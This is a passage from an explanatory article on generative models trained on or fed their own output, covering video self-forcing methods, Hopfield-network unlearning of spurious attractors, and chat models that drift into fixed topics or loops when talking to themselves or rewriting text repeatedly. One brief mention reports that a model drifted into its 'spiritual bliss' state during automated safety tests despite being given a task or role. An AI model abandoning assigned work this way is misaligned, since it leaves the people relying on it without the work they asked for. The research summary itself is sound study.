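| Generated by the model | 84.31 | 84.26 | 0.05 |

The last column is good evidence that training on its own frames made the model more tolerant of its errors. But these clips were no longer than the training clips, and Huang and colleagues report that quality still declines in much longer videos. *HiAR* (2026) attributes part of the decline to Self Forcing treating each finished frame as perfectly clean, so that the model relies fully on any errors in it.

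Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Forcing++*, extended the training to long videos even though the larger model could generate only short ones. Their model generates a long video, and the larger model then guides it on short segments of that video. The longest videos lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, more than 50 times as long as the baseline's, and almost reached the limit of the model's frame-numbering system.

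*Self Gradient Forcing* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the training length at five seconds but changes what the model learns. In Self Forcing, the model uses errors in later frames to learn how to read its stored record of earlier frames, but not how to write that record in a useful form. Self Gradient Forcing generates the clip first and then processes it again, so that those errors can improve both reading and writing. Its model did about as well as Self Forcing at five seconds, and was substantially better at keeping people and backgrounds the same at 60 and 240 seconds.

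A frozen picture is perfectly stable, so *Recency Forcing* (2026) also measures movement in 60-second videos. Its model scored 75.5 for movement and Self Forcing scored 34.5, although both scored about 97 for keeping the subject consistent.

### Unlearning an attractor

In *Recurrent dreams and filling in*, Piekniewski suggested removing attractors such as the red curb by letting the model dream until it reached one and then running the training rule in reverse, which should make the attractor unstable. He also suggested that sleep might do this for animals, so that their predictions could reach further ahead, but he didn't test either idea.

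Two papers in *Nature* had made similar proposals in 1983. John Hopfield, David Feinstein and Richard Palmer used a type of memory network Hopfield had described a year earlier. It has N units, each with the value +1 or −1, and it stores a pattern by strengthening the connections between units with the same value and weakening those between units with different values. When the network starts from a damaged pattern, the units update one another until they settle, ideally on the original. The stored patterns are attractors, but the network also acquires false ones, such as mixtures of three memories.

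To unlearn, the network starts from a random state and settles into some state s. The program then slightly changes every connection w between two units i and j:

new wᵢⱼ = old wᵢⱼ − (ε/N) · sᵢ · sⱼ

This is the storage rule with its sign reversed and a small strength ε. The network always settles by moving to states of lower energy, which is calculated from the connections. The change raises the energy of s by about εN/2 and that of any other state by m² times as much, where m is 1 for a state identical to s and about 0 for an unrelated one. A mixture of three random memories has m = 0.5 with each of them, so unlearning the mixture raises each memory's energy only a quarter as much as the mixture's.

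The random starts sometimes lead to real memories, which the procedure also weakens. But the network settles most often into the attractors that draw in the most states, so the procedure weakens those the most. Hopfield and colleagues found that a moderate amount of unlearning reduced the false memories and made the real ones more equally accessible. Too much unlearning destroys the real memories as well. In the other paper, Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed that the brain does something similar in dream sleep, which would explain why we forget most dreams, but this remains a hypothesis.

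In 1987, David Kleinfeld and D. B. Pendergraft reported that unlearning increases the number of patterns a Hopfield network can store. A standard network of N neurons can hold about 0.14N random patterns. In 2019, Alberto Fachechi, Elena Agliari and Adriano Barra calculated that a related rule, which removes false memories while reinforcing real ones, raises the limit to N.

The Boltzmann machine, which Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski developed in the 1980s, gives unlearning a stopping point. Its training strengthens a connection according to how often two units agree when the network receives data, and weakens it according to how often they agree when the network runs freely. The two effects cancel once the rates match, so the network unlearns only what it produces too often.

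Piekniewski's version has a problem that Hopfield's doesn't, because PVM learns from prediction errors, while Hopfield's rule uses the state itself, which is never zero. In a dream, each new frame is a copy of the last prediction, so the units that predict pixels have no error. Their correction is therefore zero, and reversing it changes nothing. Units in higher layers can still have errors, because the program doesn't replace the compressed values they predict. The program could train the pixel units on the real frame that followed the curb in the training video, but then it wouldn't need to reverse the sign.

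## Where do chat models end up when they talk to themselves?

A chat model can also receive its own output as input, one whole message at a time. In some experiments, two copies of a model hold a conversation, with a program passing each copy's messages to the other. In others, one model repeatedly rewrites a text, starting each time from its previous version. In both cases, the model generates all the text except the opening and any repeated instruction.

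Both set-ups differ from free running. In a conversation, the chat template marks the partner's words as a user's message, so the model replies to them instead of continuing them. This can change its behaviour, since models often correct errors in someone else's text that they would leave alone in their own. In repeated rewriting, the model usually sees only the latest version, so the process can return exactly to an earlier state.

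Two copies may also settle into a topic or style and never leave it, even though they write new sentences at every turn. The attractor is then a region of similar texts rather than a fixed point such as a red curb or a repeated sentence, and identifying it requires deciding which texts count as similar.

### Claude and "spiritual bliss"

Anthropic described the best-known case in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests and risks published with its release. It connected two copies of the model with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom" and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90% to 100% of them, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other at length. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis or almost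 empty messages.

The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. Some other averages are less informative. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, but a single transcript contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total uses.

Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a task or role in them. But when the two copies could end their conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had typically not reached the spiritual phase. That phase may therefore depend on a program that keeps prompting the models for another message.

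The pattern changed in later models. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. 57% of Opus 4.6's conversations shrank to exchanges of single emojis, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has no section on self-conversations.

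Models from other companies can reach a similar state. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, let six models from different families talk to themselves for 60 messages, and several converged on spiritual bliss. They then gave the models safety tests. The models responded safely more often after a conversation than without one, and most often after reaching the blissful state.

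These themes can also come up without a conversation partner. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes prompts that keep a single model's attention on its own processing. Given these prompts, GPT, Claude and Gemini models wrote reports of experience that resembled one another more closely than their answers to control prompts did. An open-ended conversation between two AI systems steers them toward similar topics, because the only subject it gives them is the situation itself.

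### Other models, other endings

In February 2026, an AI safety researcher ran similar conversations with more than a dozen models. Each lasted 30 turns and began with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and one of five openings, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?"

Each of the leading commercial models ended its conversations in roughly the same way each time. GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and procedures and kept revising them. Grok 4.1 Fast produced increasingly extravagant strings of invented scientific words. Claude Opus 4.5 discussed its own honesty and self-awareness, said goodbye, exchanged a few empty messages and then remarked on the silence. In a conversation that started with climbing, two copies of GPT-5.2 first offered sensible advice, then spent several turns on how gyms grade their routes, and ended up repeating the same two short sentences about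 grades.

The most exact loops came from OLMo, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). OLMo first learns to predict text. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The checkpoints below come from two versions of OLMo, one of which reasons before it answers, so the rows do not track a single model through training.

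| Checkpoint | What the conversations contained |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, step 1,000 | Repeated lists of an assistant's duties, with a growing chain of postscripts |
| Fine-tuning, step 6,000 | Exact two-turn loops from all five openings |
| After DPO | Programming tutorials, fantasy stories and other varied material |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Physics, gene editing, deep-sea animals |
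| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Short, meditative messages from four of five openings |

In one two-turn loop, the first copy kept writing that, as an AI, it had no personal desires, and the second kept thanking it for its understanding. In other loops, both copies sent the same long offer of help back and forth. Some of these loops began as early as the second turn.

Pairing different models produced stranger material but did not prevent a loop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote vows and rituals in its honour. Sonnet eventually pointed out that they were only elaborating on their own output and suggested stopping, but they still finished by repeating that synchroil was at rest.

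The researcher also tried to prevent GPT-5.2's usual ending with rules that banned frameworks, version numbers, code, decision trees and similar things, and asked for a natural conversation. The conversation began as an ordinary discussion of why busy days feel alike. By turn 22, the model's messages included a request for its partner to pick two words from a menu so that the model could select a ten-minute task. Under the same rules, but with climbing as the topic, all three conversations stayed on climbing. They read like an engineer's fault analysis, with long chains of causes from a badly placed foot to a slipping hand.

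Five conversations per model are too few to estimate how often an ending occurs. If a model reached an ending in 50% of its conversations, all five would still show it about 3% of the time, and with this many models that could easily happen to one of them by chance. The five openings are also similar, since each offers the model complete freedom, and the descriptions of the endings rely mostly on one person's reading.

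Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, used more conversations and a numerical measure. Two copies of a model argued opposite sides of one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. A program turned each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. The debates began close together and moved towards different regions for different models.

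To measure how separate these regions were, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between the final messages of one model and those of its nearest neighbour by the first model's own spread:

S = d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's final messages from their centre. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and the researchers took any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But d² already includes the spread of both groups, so S can never be below 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Their other checks give better evidence. For the models they reran with three random seeds, the debates ended in similar regions each time, and different models still ended in different regions when both copies of a model were neutral participants.

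In debates between different models, each tended to move towards its partner's region, but some moved more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the discussion itself. GPT-4.1 nano changed easily.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Repeated rewriting leads to more regular cycles. An earlier experiment with greedy decoding found that a chain of paraphrases soon settles on one sentence or a few. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase texts for 15 rounds with some randomness (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9). Each round produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the next input.

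The texts tended to alternate between two forms. If Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the share of characters that must change to turn one text into another, the strength of a two-step cycle over M rounds is

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), for i from 3 to M

τ is 1 for a perfect two-step cycle but also for a text that never changes, so Wang and colleagues also compared every round with every other. Even-numbered rounds resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones, while neighbouring rounds differed more. For English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. A single paraphrase typically changed about 68% of the characters, so τ would have been only about 0.32 if texts two rounds apart had differed that much.

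Their explanation is that paraphrasing is invertible. If B is a paraphrase of A, A is also a paraphrase of B, so returning to A is always a correct answer. Returning to the original human sentence was improbable at first, but after a few rounds each text was almost as easy to predict from its successor as from its predecessor. Four other invertible tasks also produced two-step cycles. With longer texts, τ was 0.87 for translating back and forth and 0.86 for polishing, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing.

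Invertibility makes a return possible, but the model must also rank a few forms above all the others. Suppose it ranks every paraphrase of a sentence and always writes the highest-ranked one that differs from its input. Whatever the original sentence was, the model soon writes the top-ranked form, A, then the second, B, then A again. If it must also avoid the version before the input, it writes A, B, C and returns to A. Wang and colleagues found this change from two steps to three when they also showed the model the previous version and required something different from both.

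Most of their attempts to break the cycle only weakened it. It persisted when the researchers chose randomly among four prompts and when they rotated four models, which suggests that the models favour similar wordings. Higher temperatures made the texts vary more, but the alternation remained until the output became nonsense. Prompting for more varied grammar lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67. When the researchers altered 5% of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Choosing the least predictable of several candidates also weakened the cycle, but lost more of the meaning. They recommend picking a candidate at random as a compromise.

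### How large a push does it take?

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) tested whether such end states withstand a disturbance by inserting text into loops that had already settled. Most of the 37 experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in loops of 30 steps. A program grouped the texts by similarity and recorded which group each loop ended in.

In loops that added each output to a growing transcript, inserting about 40 tokens (roughly two sentences) written to look like a natural continuation was enough for half the runs to end in a different group from an undisturbed run with the same prompt. Even without an insertion, two runs ended in different groups 35% of the time because the model samples tokens at random. Larger insertions raised the share of runs ending in a different group to at most 67%, so the disturbance accounted for no more than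 32 percentage points.

Lasting change took much more text and depended on how much of the earlier text the program kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens moved 36% of the loops out of their original group for the rest of the run, but only about 16% stayed in the group they first moved to. When the program kept everything, about half the loops left their original group permanently after a 400-token insertion, and 75% to 80% did after 1,500 tokens. It took roughly 1,500 inserted tokens for half the loops to stay in the new group.

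The loops with shorter memory therefore seemed to be pulled back toward their original state partly because the inserted text had usually dropped out of the context before the final measurement. Repeating one passage to reach a given length moved 54% to 58% of the loops out of their group, while joining different passages to reach that length moved 74% to 79%.

Loops that replaced the old text with each new output seemed very easy to redirect, mostly because the test made the inserted text the whole of the next state, so the loop moved by definition. When Kaplanski let the model read the inserted text without making it the next state, only 12% to 32% of the loops changed group.

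### Agents with nothing to do

In a conversation, a model has to reply to somebody. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) removed that requirement by running single agents. Each agent had a notebook that lasted between turns and a way to message a human operator, and was told that it had no task and could do what it wanted. It ran for ten cycles, and its last message in one cycle became a note to itself in the next. The study ran each of six models three times.

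| Model | Carried out projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent began with ant colonies, invented a search method in which simulated ants leave a chemical warning as well as a trail, and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, but it found four bugs by reading the code. A Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and then designed an easier prediction.

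The agents didn't settle into loops, though ten cycles may be too few for loops to form. The temperature was never above 0.2, which makes repeated runs more alike, so three matching runs are weaker evidence than they seem. The operator's replies also affected what the agents did. In 18 further runs without the messaging tool, no agent experimented on itself, and all followed one of the other two patterns.

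### Preference, feedback or pretraining?

These end states can be read as showing what a model prefers. Nobody else chooses the topic, and the choices are often stable and specific to the model. OpenAI's models built things both in conversation and alone, which fits the mostly technical texts that GPT-OSS wrote without a prompt. Claude Opus 4 also described its own transcripts with apparent wonder when Anthropic showed them to it.

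But a model can call a state joyful without steering towards it. The copies of Claude Opus 4 that could leave the conversation did so before they reached bliss, and Mythos Preview ended up discussing its inability to stop in more than half of its conversations. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 choose between pairs of tasks, the model avoided harmful ones and liked having a free choice, but showed no consistent preference for any topic. Anthropic is unsure whether to regard the later models' habits as personalities or styles acquired in training.

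A second possible explanation is that a feedback loop amplifies a small bias. *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the conversations to a game in which an image generator repeatedly copies its own picture, which tends to end in grotesque caricatures of black people. Each copy can exaggerate the last one slightly. Suppose a conversation starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about spiritual matters, and each turn multiplies the odds by 1.3. A single reply would look normal, but after 27 turns the conversation would probably be about spiritual matters. This fits the gradual progress from philosophy to gratitude to bliss.

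*The bliss attractor as entropy minimum* repeats an objection that Clara Collier raised in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Kyle Fish and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. She pointed out that feedback should produce more and more output, yet the conversations end in silence. Neither researcher had an answer. But feedback can also amplify brevity. If every message is 20% shorter than the last, a 200-word message shrinks to about two words in 20 turns. The problem with the feedback explanation is that it could fit almost any ending unless someone first measures the bias that feedback amplifies.

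The third reading is that a long, unusual conversation weakens the effect of the assistant training, and the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, when it only predicted text. Ko and Geiping cite research that found a direction in models' internal activity along which they drift from the assistant role, especially in conversations about the models themselves or with vulnerable users. Early in fine-tuning, OLMo also repeated individual tokens more, as a model trained only to predict text might.

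The rest of the OLMo results fit this reading less well. The worst loops came after thousands of steps of fine-tuning and consisted of an assistant's stock phrases, which the model would have learned from its example conversations. Successive checkpoints of the same version share their pretraining, yet their conversations ended very differently. Later training must therefore strongly influence the end state, even if some of the material comes from pretraining.

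The readings can also be true together, since a weak preference is one kind of bias that feedback could amplify, but they make different predictions. If the end state is a preference, a model should return to it after a change of subject, and should give up something else it prefers to stay there. If feedback is responsible, replacing one copy's messages with neutral ones written by people should stop the drift, and the bias in single replies should predict how fast the drift happens. If the model is reverting to pretraining, the original pretrained model should predict the late messages of a conversation much better than the early ones. OLMo's pretrained weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power could run that last test.
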